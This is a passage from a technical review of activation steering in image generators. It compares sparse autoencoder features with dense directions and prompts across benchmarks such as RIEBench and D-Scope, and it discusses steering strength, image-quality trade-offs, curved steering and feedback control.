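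FID compares two sets of pictures. An image network turns every picture into a vector, and the distance between the sets is

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_r\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the edited pictures, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are those for a reference set. FID can reveal that steered pictures have become less realistic or less varied overall. It needs thousands of pictures to be stable and cannot show whether any particular edit succeeded. A thousand flawless anime edits would have a poor FID against a set of photographs. Some faults hardly affect it, as in the TIDE experiment on FLUX Dev, where colours ended up on the wrong objects while FID barely moved.

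One can also show both pictures to a vision-language model and ask whether the dress is now red and whether anything else looks wrong. The model can report a missing change and a deformed hand in the same answer, which no similarity score can do. Its answer depends on how the question is worded and is usually on a coarse scale. Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini in their FLUX.1 work to judge how well descriptions fitted features, not how well edits turned out. The best evidence on how reliably automatic judges assess steering comes from work on language models, discussed at the end of this section.

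### Why control needs two numbers

An edit should be judged by both its target gain and how much it changes the rest of the image. An edit with zero strength changes nothing, while generating a new image from a new prompt may achieve the target but lose the rest of the original. On SANA-Sprint, Xu and colleagues found that a rewritten prompt and a dense steering direction had almost the same target gain, but the rewritten prompt changed the surroundings 2.7 times as much.

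Dividing the gain by the distortion doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio favours tiny edits. An edit with a gain of 0.01 and a distortion of 0.01 would beat one with a gain of 0.20 and a distortion of 0.25, even if nobody could see the first change.

A curve shows both distortion, on the horizontal axis, and target similarity, on the vertical axis, with one point for each edit strength. In an invented example, method A has a similarity gain of 0.08 at an LPIPS of 0.10 and 0.28 at 0.30, while method B has a gain of 0.12 at 0.10 and 0.24 at 0.20. A reaches the higher maximum, but a straight line between its two points gives a gain of only 0.18 at an LPIPS of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for B. B is therefore the better choice if LPIPS can't exceed 0.20, but only A has been shown to reach a gain of 0.28.

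The curve nearer the top left is better. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much change to the picture is acceptable.

### RIEBench: moving features between two pictures

Surkov and colleagues used such curves in RIEBench, their benchmark for editing pictures through the activations of SDXL Turbo, a U-Net generator. Each case is a masked pair of pictures, like those the group uses to find features, such as a bunny with big eyes and a pig with big eyes. The generator draws both in four steps, then repeats the bunny run with features from the pig run added and some of the bunny's features subtracted. The prompt still asks for a bunny, so a successful edit has to counteract it.

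The prompts come from PIEBench, an existing collection for testing image editing. The group took up to 50 examples of each edit type and wrote the segmentation prompts by hand. They kept a pair only if both pictures showed what they should and the masks covered exactly the relevant parts. This left 296 pairs across nine edit types:

| Edit type | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Change an object | 36 |
| Add an object | 27 |
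| Delete an object | 43 |
| Change content | 21 |
| Change pose | 20 |
| Change colour | 30 |
| Change material | 26 |
| Change background | 46 |
| Change style | 47 |

The filter makes the comparison cleaner but narrower. It keeps only edits that SDXL Turbo can already produce from a prompt, so the benchmark has no cases where prompting fails, which is where steering would be most useful.

For most types of edit, the added features keep their positions from the source picture, so the features of a pig's snout go where the snout was. To add an object, the group reads the features of both pictures at the place where the new object should appear. To delete one, they compare the object with its surroundings in the same picture, subtract the features typical of the object and add those typical of the surroundings.

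The group compared SAE features with two alternatives. One transfers individual neurons, of which each of the four blocks has 51,200. The other, dense steering, uses no dictionary and instead subtracts the block's whole update inside the bunny's mask and adds the whole update from inside the pig's mask. For features and neurons, both the number transferred and the strength were varied, but dense steering allowed only the strength to vary. The group measured CLIP similarity to the new prompt and LPIPS over the whole picture.

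At equal distortion, SAE features produced images that matched the new prompt more closely than neurons or dense steering for every edit type except deleting objects. Neurons still covered a good range of the trade-off between distortion and prompt match, and the researchers call dense steering "highly effective".

Transferring every active feature at strength 1 is the same as dense steering, which transfers the whole update, apart from the reconstruction error. Surkov and colleagues observed that the more features they moved, the closer the result came to dense steering. The advantage of the dictionary is that one can transfer only some of the features. If the pig's picture also has warmer light, dense steering transfers the light along with the snout, whereas a selection of features can leave the light out.

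Deleting an object often failed because the object moved to another part of the picture, probably because the original prompt still includes it. When the object's features are removed from one place, the later blocks can draw it somewhere else, which raises the distortion without bringing the picture closer to the new prompt.

RIEBench shows that selected sets of features can beat dense steering in a U-Net. It doesn't test single features, since a set could include 160 of them. Each curve is based on 20 to 47 pairs, so small gaps between methods could be due to chance.

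### The same pairs at fixed distortion

Yeung and colleagues used the 296 pairs to compare dictionaries for whole denoising runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, another U-Net. They measured the gain in CLIP similarity at LPIPS values of 0.15 and 0.25 instead of using the curve.

For each pair, they encode the activations of the two runs at six steps, average each over the edited object, and take the full difference between the two codes. The decoder turns this difference into a steering vector. They add it at four strengths, up to 1.5 times the standard deviation of the activations, and also record the unsteered picture. They average gain and LPIPS over all pairs, then interpolate linearly between neighbouring strengths to estimate the gain at the two fixed distances. Six pairs stayed unedited because their masks were too small for the generator's 8×8 grid.

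One of the methods adds an ordinary dense direction, the difference between the two objects' average activations, and uses no dictionary. The table gives the main results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The gains are evidently on a larger scale than raw cosines, so they can be compared only with one another.

| Source of the steering vector | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
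| ReSAE | 0.184 (0.058 to 0.304) | 0.337 (0.195 to 0.489) |
| One SAE per step, on residuals | 0.198 (0.076 to 0.321) | 0.365 (0.198 to 0.535) |
| One SAE per step, on activations | 0.190 (0.072 to 0.305) | 0.387 (0.228 to 0.530) |
| One SAE on ordinary trajectories | 0.146 (0.014 to 0.265) | 0.330 (0.175 to 0.487) |
| One SAE shared by all steps | 0.106 (−0.005 to 0.221) | 0.204 (0.031 to 0.371) |
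| No dictionary | 0.139 (0.018 to 0.259) | 0.319 (0.157 to 0.486) |

ReSAE's gain exceeds the dense direction's by 0.045 at the lower distortion and by 0.018 at the higher one, and both differences are small compared with the intervals. Methods with overlapping intervals can still differ reliably, because they all edited the same pairs and an easy pair helps all of them. Yeung and colleagues therefore also computed intervals for the paired differences between methods. Most of these intervals included zero. Among the methods at their default settings, the only clear difference was ReSAE's lead over the shared dictionary at an LPIPS of 0.25.

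A method's settings can matter as much as its design. The separate SAEs in the table keep ten features active per step, which adds up to about as many over the whole run as ReSAE uses. With 50 active features per step, the activation-trained version's gain at the lower distortion drops from 0.190 to 0.099, a change larger than most of the differences between designs.

This test was also unlikely to reveal an advantage for dictionaries. Decoding the full difference between two codes gives

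$$W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z})=\hat{\mathbf{x}}'-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\approx\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x},$$

which is close to the dense direction by construction. Nobody selected the features that mattered and left out the rest. Taken together with RIEBench, the result suggests that any advantage over dense steering comes from selecting features, and that merely passing a difference through a dictionary adds little. The two studies also differ in generator and in where they intervene, however. Yeung and colleagues edited only a layer in the middle of the network, and in SDXL Turbo the middle block was the one where edits had the least effect.

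Methods with the same average LPIPS can change individual pictures by very different amounts. One might barely change half the pairs and severely distort the other half, while another changes all of them moderately.

### D-Scope: one feature against a prompt and a dense direction

Xu and colleagues ran the main test of single features in DiTs. They tested 1,000 edits, using ten source prompts for each of 100 target concepts. The concepts were divided equally among colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly instead of straight hair), and state or shape. The team ran every edit with three different samples of starting noise on SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt and the multi-step SANA.

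D-Scope retrieves and adds one feature per case. Two reference methods, called oracles, use more information about the intended result.

The prompt oracle generates a new picture from the same starting noise, using a prompt that describes the whole edited scene, such as "a single rose in full bloom in a garden with morning dew". Despite the name, any user could write such a prompt, so this is the practical alternative to steering.

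The dense oracle needs the picture that the prompt oracle produces. It averages the activations over the object in that picture, subtracts the corresponding average from the source picture and scales the result to length 1:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{dense}}=\frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{target}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{source}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{target}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{source}}\rVert}$$

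Xu and colleagues then add this direction under the same conditions as a feature, with the same mask and the same ten strengths. The comparison therefore isolates the choice of direction. The target gains below are again in thousandths:

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt oracle | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| Dense oracle | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| One feature, best dictionary | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
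| One feature, average of 15 dictionaries | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Best dictionary as a share of the dense oracle | 86% | 78% | 86% |
| Average dictionary as a share of the dense oracle | 79% | 69% | 82% |

The feature results use contrastive retrieval. A dictionary trained with the L1 rule had the highest gain on each generator.

These are good results for a single feature, because the dense oracle uses a finished version of the edit, while D-Scope uses only the words and a prebuilt index. One would expect the dense direction to do better, since it can combine every difference between the two pictures, including changes that a dictionary divides among several features.

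Single features look weaker when compared with the prompt. The average dictionary reached 81% of the prompt's gain on SANA-Sprint, 72% on SANA and only 55% on Nitro. On Nitro, even the dense direction reached only 80%, so the dictionaries don't account for the whole shortfall there. Adding one fixed vector to every token of the object after one middle layer apparently has limited effect in that generator.

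Two details of the test probably lower the prompt's score. A new prompt can shift the object, but the test always scores the rectangle where the object was originally. The prompt also gets only one attempt per noise sample, while the dense direction and the features get ten. That may explain why the dense oracle scores slightly higher than the prompt on SANA-Sprint, though the difference is smaller than the prompt's variation between noise samples.

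The percentages are ratios of average gains, not success rates. A dictionary at 86% might come close to the dense direction in every case, or match it in most and fail completely in the rest. Xu and colleagues also picked the best of the 15 dictionaries using the same 1,000 cases they scored it on. Some of its lead may be luck, so the average dictionary's score is a safer guide to what a new user should expect.

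### Ten attempts and one encoder

In the D-Scope benchmark, Xu and colleagues choose a strength for each feature and each dense direction separately in every case. They generate ten steered pictures, at strengths from 0.05 to 1.50, and keep the one with the highest target gain, using the change outside the mask only to break ties.

This rule tends to give even a useless direction a positive score. Suppose the direction has no real effect on the requested attribute and the ten scores fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the fluctuations are independent, the highest of the ten averages about $1.54\,\sigma$. Pictures at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the actual average is probably lower. But the weakest strength changes almost nothing, so its score will nearly always be close to zero, and the best score will rarely fall far below that. The average gain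 was positive for all dictionaries on all generators, but the selection rule alone would make that likely. Adding random directions to the benchmark would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

The number of attempts cannot explain all of the gains, because direct and contrastive retrieval both had ten attempts per case. The higher gains with contrastive retrieval must come from the choice of feature.

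The dense oracle benefits from the same rule, which makes its comparison with features fairer but doesn't remove the distortion. Adding the same amount to both gains always raises the ratio of the smaller to the larger. For example, if the true gains are 25 for a feature and 35 for the dense direction, the ratio is 71%. If selection adds 5 to both, the gains become 30 and 40, and the ratio rises to 75%.

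A user who looks at ten versions and keeps the best may well get results like those in the benchmark, but a tool that applies one preset strength would do worse. To estimate the tool's performance, one would choose the strength on some cases and report the gain on others. RIEBench and the test by Yeung and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing methods along a curve instead of at each case's best point.

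A second problem is that the benchmark uses SigLIP 2 to search for features, set the strength of edits and score the results. If SigLIP 2 wrongly associates some visual pattern with "wooden", the search can return a feature for that pattern, and the same error then raises the score of the edited picture. The dense oracle's direction comes from activations, so it uses SigLIP 2 only for strength and scoring. Errors in retrieval can therefore inflate the features' share of the dense gain. Rescoring the finished pictures with an unrelated encoder would test this without generating new ones.

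The strength search can also favour damaged pictures. The version with the highest similarity may have overdrawn wood grain and a table missing a leg, and neither the target gain nor the distance outside the mask penalises such damage.

### What people have judged

People could catch such faults, but human ratings of steered images are scarce. In the most direct example, Daujotas had one rater check whether the intended change was visible for 200 features in Kandinsky 2.2, which receives its instructions as CLIP vectors. The study did not compare the features with a prompt or a dense direction.

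RIEBench had people inspect the original pictures and the masks, but it scored the edits with CLIP and LPIPS. Xu and colleagues used human labels in a separate experiment on detecting nudity, but not to judge their steering benchmark. Yeung and colleagues used automatic scores throughout. The claim that single features come close to dense directions in a DiT therefore rests entirely on automatic measures.

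A useful human study could simply show raters the source picture and two unlabelled edits, one made with a feature and the other with a dense direction or a new prompt. Raters would say which edit shows the requested change better, which preserves the rest of the picture better, and whether either looks broken. Asking these questions separately would keep a strong but destructive edit from winning on overall impression.

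### A less favourable comparison in language models

For language models, a larger benchmark reached a much more negative conclusion. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts at each of four layers. The model answers ordinary instructions while a method tries to work a concept into the text. A language model acting as judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

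$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c},$$

which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and zero as soon as any rating is zero. Half of the instructions serve to choose the strength, and the other half provide the score.

Prompting averaged 0.894, and LoRA, a light form of finetuning, averaged 0.615. A dense direction, computed as the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the poor SAE result to the automatic descriptions of the features, which often focus on single words and miss broader ideas.

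*Steering LLMs?*, published in 2026 as a partial rebuttal, tested that explanation. It replaced the automatic descriptions with topic tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature got a tag if it was active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on others. The paper also used cross-validation to choose the strength for each feature separately. With tags from several of the forums, SAE features roughly matched the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

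The rebuttal also changed the test by keeping only the 50 best matches between features and tags per forum. Prompting improved with these labels too, perhaps because they are simpler, so part of the improvement may come from easier concepts. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap between SAE features and prompting mostly closed in the rating for the concept itself.

The same work found several examples where the judge gave steered text zero points for the concept, and therefore an overall score of zero, even though the text clearly matched the label. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat more generous ratings than the judge on some scales. The trial found no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out. A vision-language model that rates edited pictures would also need to be checked against human ratings.

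In AxBench, SAE features scored 18% of what prompting did, compared with 55% to 81% for the average dictionary in D-Scope. This gap doesn't show that steering works better in image generators, because the two scores penalise different failures. AxBench gives no points for incoherent text, but in D-Scope a broken image can keep its full target gain as long as SigLIP 2 still recognises the requested attribute.

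## Setting the strength: when a stronger edit costs image quality

A feature supplies the direction of an edit but not its size, so the user has to choose a steering strength. As the strength rises from zero, a picture typically goes through four stages. At first, nothing visibly changes. Then the wanted change appears and grows. Next, the wanted change levels off, while the rest of the picture grows less like the original. Finally, the picture breaks down, with garish colours, smeared textures or deformed objects.

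Xu and colleagues show the target gain levelling off with feature 5824 from one of their SANA-Sprint dictionaries, which they use for the query "red dress". Doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 doesn't raise the target gain, but it nearly doubles the LPIPS distance outside the dress. This is one example, and the plateau will start at a different strength for other features and images.

The benchmark's rule for choosing a strength uses the change outside the dress only to break ties, so it does little to prevent this waste. If the gain at 0.30 were higher by one part in a million, the rule would select 0.30, with almost twice the distortion. The published distortion figures for single features are therefore probably higher than what a user would get by stopping at a lower strength.

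Part of the plateau may come from the score. Once the crop plainly shows a red dress, a deeper red hardly brings it closer to the words "red dress". The generator can also flatten the response, because transformer blocks normalise the length of each token before they use it, which leaves mainly its direction. If the added vector is at right angles to the token, the cosine between the edited token and the feature direction is

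$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the steering strength. This gives 0.15 at a strength of 0.15 and 0.29 at 0.30, so doubling the strength still nearly doubles the effect. From 0.75 to 1.50 it rises only from 0.60 to 0.83. Normalisation can thus explain why very strong edits level off, but not why the red dress did.

### Why strong edits damage the picture

The later blocks of a generator are trained only on activations that the earlier blocks produce. A strong edit can give them an off-distribution activation, one unlike those the generator produces by itself. Any errors they make in processing it enter the latent, and in a multi-step run the next step starts from that damaged latent.

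An edit can be off-distribution even if it turns the token by only a few degrees. SANA-Sprint's token vectors have 1,152 dimensions. If a token has length 100 and its content spreads evenly over them, its component along any one direction is typically about $100/\sqrt{1152} \approx 2.9$. A strength of 0.15 adds 15 along the feature's direction, about five times the typical component, and a strength of 0.30 adds about ten times as much. Real activations spread unevenly, so the actual ratios could be much higher or lower.

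The feature's own activations are a better guide to how strong an edit should be. Suppose a "red" feature reaches 12 on the reddest fabric in the data. Adding 10 to a blue dress keeps the feature within the range that the later blocks normally receive, while adding 60 pushes it far outside. An edit within the range can still go wrong, since the feature may never have occurred together with the rest of the token's content. An edit beyond it can also succeed, and Daujotas's edits to Kandinsky's input did so at 7.5 times the highest activation.

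### Steering that improves the picture

Adding vectors doesn't have to lower image quality. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* starts from generators whose weights other groups had tuned by reinforcement learning to raise a score such as PickScore, a network's estimate of how much people will like an image. The paper tests how much of the improvement a constant shift can reproduce. It freezes the untuned generator and adds learned vectors to the outputs of its blocks, using the same vectors for every prompt and token. The vectors are trained so that the steered generator's predictions match those of the tuned one, without using the score itself.

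On six tuned image generators based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 Dev, the vectors reproduced 90% to 96% of the improvement in the score. In a study with 50 prompts and 25 human raters, steered pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 won 60% to 65% of comparisons with pictures from the untuned generator, counting ties as half a win.

To separate the effect of an edit's direction from that of its size, a control replaced the fitted vectors with random vectors of the same lengths. The fitted vectors raised PickScore by 1.42 points, while the random ones lowered it by 4.70. Whether the later blocks can use an added vector therefore depends heavily on its direction, and a strength that is safe for one feature may ruin the image with another.

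In the same experiments, more strength helped when the vectors were too short. A simpler set of vectors, the average difference between the activations of the tuned and untuned generators, raised PickScore by 0.95. Stretching them to the lengths of the fitted vectors increased the gain to 1.23, so their main problem was length. For a generator tuned to write legible text in images, the averaged vectors recovered only 21.5% of the improvement, and length was not the main problem. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averaged ones kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain by itself.

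The better scores came with less variety. With the PickScore vectors, a measure of colour variation fell to 54% of its original value, and the variety among pictures made from the same prompt fell to 52%. The tuned generator showed almost identical declines, so they probably come from optimising for the preference score rather than from steering itself. All of these vectors are dense directions, and a whole set of them acts across the network. They show that steering can improve pictures, but a single SAE feature that someone picks for "red" has not been trained to do so.

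### Where the edit enters, and whether it replaces or repels

How quickly quality falls also depends on the place and the form of the edit. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, compared both in SafeDIG, a system meant to stop DiTs from producing harmful images. They train SAEs on the differences between activations for harmful prompts and for minimally rewritten safe versions. During generation they change an activation $\mathbf{a}$ in one of two ways:

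$$\text{Blend:}\quad \mathbf{a}' = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{a} + \beta\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}$$

$$\text{Repel:}\quad \mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \gamma\,(\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harm}} - \mathbf{a})$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harm}}$ is a reconstruction from the harmful features alone, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths. Blend moves the activation toward the full reconstruction. At $\beta = 0.2$ it moves a fifth of the way, and at $\beta = 1$ the reconstruction replaces the activation entirely, so everything the SAE failed to capture is lost. Repel pushes the activation away from its harmful part.

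In FLUX.1 Dev, FID rose more sharply at high strengths with Blend than with Repel, particularly in the single-stream blocks late in the network. Edits to the text encoder affected FID least. Evidently, an activation can be close to its SAE reconstruction and still be unsuitable for the later blocks, since Blend raised FID more even though it moves activations towards the reconstruction. Blend multiplies the distance to the reconstruction by $1-\beta$, which Xue and colleagues describe as stabilising, while pushing away from the full reconstruction would multiply it by $1+\gamma$.

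Repel's formula, which equals $(1+\gamma)\,\mathbf{a} - \gamma\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harm}}$, suggests one reason why it does less damage. If no harmful feature is active and the decoder has no constant term, $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harm}}$ is zero, and Repel at $\gamma = 0.2$ lengthens the activation by 20% without changing its direction. Normalisation in the later blocks would remove much of that change. Blend, by contrast, alters the activation whenever the reconstruction is imperfect, even if the picture contains nothing harmful.

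The table compares three sites in FLUX.1 Dev. The first FID column is for the original SAEs, and the second is for SAEs whose decoders Xue and colleagues adapted to sexual content with a small amount of extra data. The last column gives the share of images from sexual-content prompts that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe after steering with the adapted SAEs. Without steering, the share was 16.5%.

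| Site | FID, original SAE | FID, adapted decoder | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 1.65 | 1.44 | 12.9% |
| Double-stream block | 9.90 | 6.36 | 11.8% |
| Single-stream block | 12.27 | 11.89 | 14.7% |

Editing the text encoder achieves most of the reduction in the flagged share with much less distortion. Editing the double-stream block instead lowers the share by another 1.1 percentage points but raises FID from 1.44 to 6.36. The single-stream block is worse than the double-stream block on both measures.

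In Xue and colleagues' default setting, the single-stream edit acts on the last transformer block of FLUX.1, so no later block can correct the disturbance before it reaches the prediction, although the next denoising step can. In the TIDE experiment, replacing activations with reconstructions did the least damage at the last block, but that result may not carry over to SafeDIG. TIDE's reconstructions were meant to copy the activations as closely as possible. SafeDIG's SAEs are trained on differences between activations but then applied to whole activations, so their reconstructions may be much less accurate.

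The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the site, because equal strengths can produce edits of quite different sizes. At a strength of 0.2, an edit goes a fifth of the way to the reconstruction, and that distance varies with the site and the quality of the SAE.

For FLUX.1 Dev, Xue and colleagues use a default strength of 0.2 and never go above 1, to limit garbled images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, their default is 0.5 and they allow values above 1. Neither default can be used for D-Scope, which measures strength differently.

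### When no strength gives an intermediate result

So far, a stronger edit has meant a longer step along the same straight line. This assumes that the intermediate states also lie on that line. For example, if adding a vector turns straight hair coily, adding half the vector should make it wavy.

In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in FLUX.1. They chose ten concepts with five ordered attributes each. Hair, for example, could be straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily, and age ranged from preteen to elderly. Other concepts included the phases of the moon and the stages from caterpillar to butterfly. For each concept, they generated images of all five attributes from the same noise and prompt, changing only the attribute, and recorded the update that block 18 adds to each image token.

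They then measured how far the three intermediate attributes lie from the straight line between the first and the last. A score of 0 means the attribute is on the line, and 1 means its direction is perpendicular to the line. Every intermediate attribute scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7, so no choice of strength along the line can reach any of them. If the measure is a ratio of lengths, 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees.

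As the strength rises, straight steering keeps the starting attribute over a wide range and then jumps to the target. Straight hair suddenly curls, and a young face turns old without passing through middle age. Smaller increments around the jump can't produce the intermediate states if they don't lie on the straight path.

#### Following a curve

KANSteer, the method that Butt and colleagues propose, replaces the line with a curve. An encoder $e$ reads an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and returns a single number, its position along the concept. A second function, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$, turns any position into a point in activation space. The edit moves the position by $\alpha$ and adds the difference between the two points on the curve:

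$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\gamma}\big(e(\mathbf{x})+\alpha\big) - \boldsymbol{\gamma}\big(e(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

In a two-dimensional example, let the curve be $\boldsymbol{\gamma}(z) = (z,\ 2z(1-z))$, with straight hair at $z=0$, wavy hair at 0.5 and coily hair at 1. The three points are $(0,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(1,0)$. Starting from straight hair, a shift of 0.5 adds $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and gives wavy hair. From there, the same shift adds $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ and gives coily hair. Moving halfway along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ would lead to $(0.5,\,0)$, which is none of the three. If $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is a straight line, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}(z) = \mathbf{c} + z\mathbf{w}$, a shift of $\alpha$ adds $\alpha\mathbf{w}$, so ordinary steering is a special case.

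To fit the curve, Butt and colleagues take every pair of attributes $i<j$ from the same noise and the same patch, and train both functions to predict the difference between the two activations:

$$\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert \boldsymbol{\gamma}(e(\mathbf{x}_j)) - \boldsymbol{\gamma}(e(\mathbf{x}_i)) - (\mathbf{x}_j-\mathbf{x}_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Using differences removes much of what the pictures share, such as the layout and the person's identity. A second term penalises positions in the wrong order. Both functions are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build their outputs from learned functions of one variable. Each of the 3,072 coordinates of $\boldsymbol{\gamma}(z)$ is a separate smooth function of $z$, so one can plot how any of them changes along the concept.

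#### What the curve gained

The straight baseline is a dense direction that Butt and colleagues fitted to the same data. Both methods used strengths chosen on separate calibration pictures, and the test covered 3,000 pictures per concept. FID here measures the distance to pictures that FLUX.1 makes when prompted directly for each attribute. In the last row, the fit used only the first three attributes, but the test covered all five.

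| Generator | FID, straight | FID, curved | Directional CLIP, straight | Directional CLIP, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell, 1 step | 47.9 | 28.6 | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell, 4 steps | 38.2 | 28.3 | 0.086 | 0.149 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 46.7 | 33.8 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell, fitted to three attributes | 89.1 | 61.7 | 0.050 | 0.110 |

The curve brought the pictures closer to natural ones and moved them more accurately towards the requested attribute. The same curve, fitted on one-step activations, also worked unchanged in the other two generators. Both methods lost image quality beyond the range of the fit. In the hair edits, the straight direction produced artefacts where the curved one still gave curly and coily hair.

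The curved edits also changed the picture slightly less on average than the straight ones, with an LPIPS of 0.228 against 0.243 in the one-step generator, but this doesn't hold for every concept. In the butterfly series, the curve changed the picture about three times as much from the chrysalis onwards, but the straight direction changed it less because it had hardly any effect there. For an oak tree in autumn, the curve did worse on both measures, with a higher LPIPS (0.342 against 0.193) and a lower directional CLIP score (0.098 against 0.155).

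Curvature may not explain the whole improvement. KANSteer computes a position for every patch, so different patches can receive different vectors, while the straight baseline adds the same vector to all of them. Testing a straight method with a separate strength for each patch would show how much of the improvement comes from this flexibility. The curve also still leaves 47% of the variation in the activation differences unexplained in the one-step generator, compared with 62% for the line.

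None of this tests SAE features, but the result is relevant to them by analogy because a decoder direction is also a straight line. A dictionary with separate features for "wavy hair" and "coily hair" could even have an advantage. Although Butt and colleagues did not try this, a user could add the first feature for a moderate edit and switch to the second for a strong one, which would make a bent path from straight segments.

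### Correcting the edit layer by layer

An edit can also fall short because later layers partly undo it. Control theory, which studies how machines such as thermostats hold a target value, suggests that there are limits to how much raising the strength can help. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers of a network as successive moments in time. At each layer $k$, the error $\mathbf{e}_k$ is the difference between the average activation for examples with the wanted property and the average for the examples to be steered.

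They show that several common ways of steering with dense directions amount to proportional control, which adds a correction proportional to the current error. Such a controller leaves a permanent remainder if something keeps pushing back. Suppose the error is a single number, each layer restores one unit of it, and steering removes a fraction $K$:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-K)\,e_k + 1$$

The error settles at 2 with $K=0.5$ and at 1.25 with $K=0.8$, but never reaches zero. Between $K=1$ and $K=2$, each correction overshoots, so the error swings back and forth before it settles. Above $K=2$, the swings grow with every layer.

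Nguyen and colleagues therefore add two terms:

$$\mathbf{u}_k = K_p\,\mathbf{e}_k + K_i\sum_{j\le k}\mathbf{e}_j + K_d\,(\mathbf{e}_k-\mathbf{e}_{k-1})$$

The sum builds up as long as an error persists, so it can cancel a constant push in the other direction, but by itself it tends to overshoot. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces the overshoot. In measurements on the language model Qwen2.5-3B, proportional control left a lasting error. Adding the sum removed the error after a large overshoot, and using all three terms removed it with a much smaller one.

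Those measurements concern text, although the group also applied the method to image style in FLUX. SAE steering in a DiT usually has no such feedback, because it adds a vector of preset size regardless of what earlier additions achieved. Surkov and colleagues add the same vector again after every later layer in FLUX.1, which counteracts any tendency of the layers to undo the edit but could also overshoot. A feedback version for one feature could re-encode the activation at later layers and add only what is still missing, but it would need a dictionary at each of those layers.

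### Choosing a strength in practice

D-Scope measures strength relative to the root mean square length of the tokens, which a few very long tokens can inflate. In FLUX.1, Butt and colleagues found that the largest block-18 update in a picture was 120 to 160 times as long as the median one, yet removing the longest 1% of these updates made no visible difference. If 0.5% of tokens are 140 times as long as the rest, the root mean square is about ten times the length of an ordinary token, and a strength of 0.15 would add a vector 1.5 times as long as an ordinary token. Xu and colleagues worked with other generators and with the residual stream, which may have no such outliers. Still, the first check before editing should be to compare the root mean square with the median token length, which is easy to do.

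Next comes a sweep with the prompt, noise, mask and guidance scale held fixed. The steps should be small at the low end. D-Scope's ten strengths, for example, rise by 0.05 at a time up to 0.20 and by wider intervals after that. Repeating the sweep with several noise samples prevents one lucky picture from deciding the result. For every strength, one records the average target gain and the average LPIPS outside the mask, then plots one against the other. Invented values might look like this:

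| Strength | Target gain | LPIPS outside | Extra gain per unit of extra LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.031 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.19 | −0.07 |

The curve bends sharply at a strength of 0.15. Beyond this knee, each further bit of gain brings much more distortion. The gain is highest at 0.30, but it is only 0.003 higher than at 0.15, with twice the distortion. A simple rule that finds the knee here is to take the lowest strength that reaches 90% of the highest gain. Stopping at the first small increase in gain could set the strength too low, because the curve can also be nearly flat at the start, before the edit takes effect.

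The images around the knee still need checking at full size, because both numbers can miss local damage. If the image at the knee has artefacts, the next option in a multi-step generator is to steer in fewer of its steps, as Shabalin and colleagues did in FLUX.1. The sweep then has to be repeated, because steering in fewer steps reduces the total amount added.

If increasing the strength has no effect at first and then changes the image all at once, a user may still want a result in between. In that case, it makes more sense to look for a feature for the intermediate state, such as wavy hair, than to keep adjusting the strength of the feature for coily hair.

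## Unintended changes to the rest of the image

Even at a well-chosen strength, an edit can change things the user wanted to keep, either in other parts of the image or in other attributes of the same object. When someone turns a dress red, the curtains behind it may also change, or the dress may become longer or turn from cotton to satin. A mask helps protect the curtains but not the dress's length or fabric, and LPIPS measured outside the mask detects only changes like the one to the curtains.

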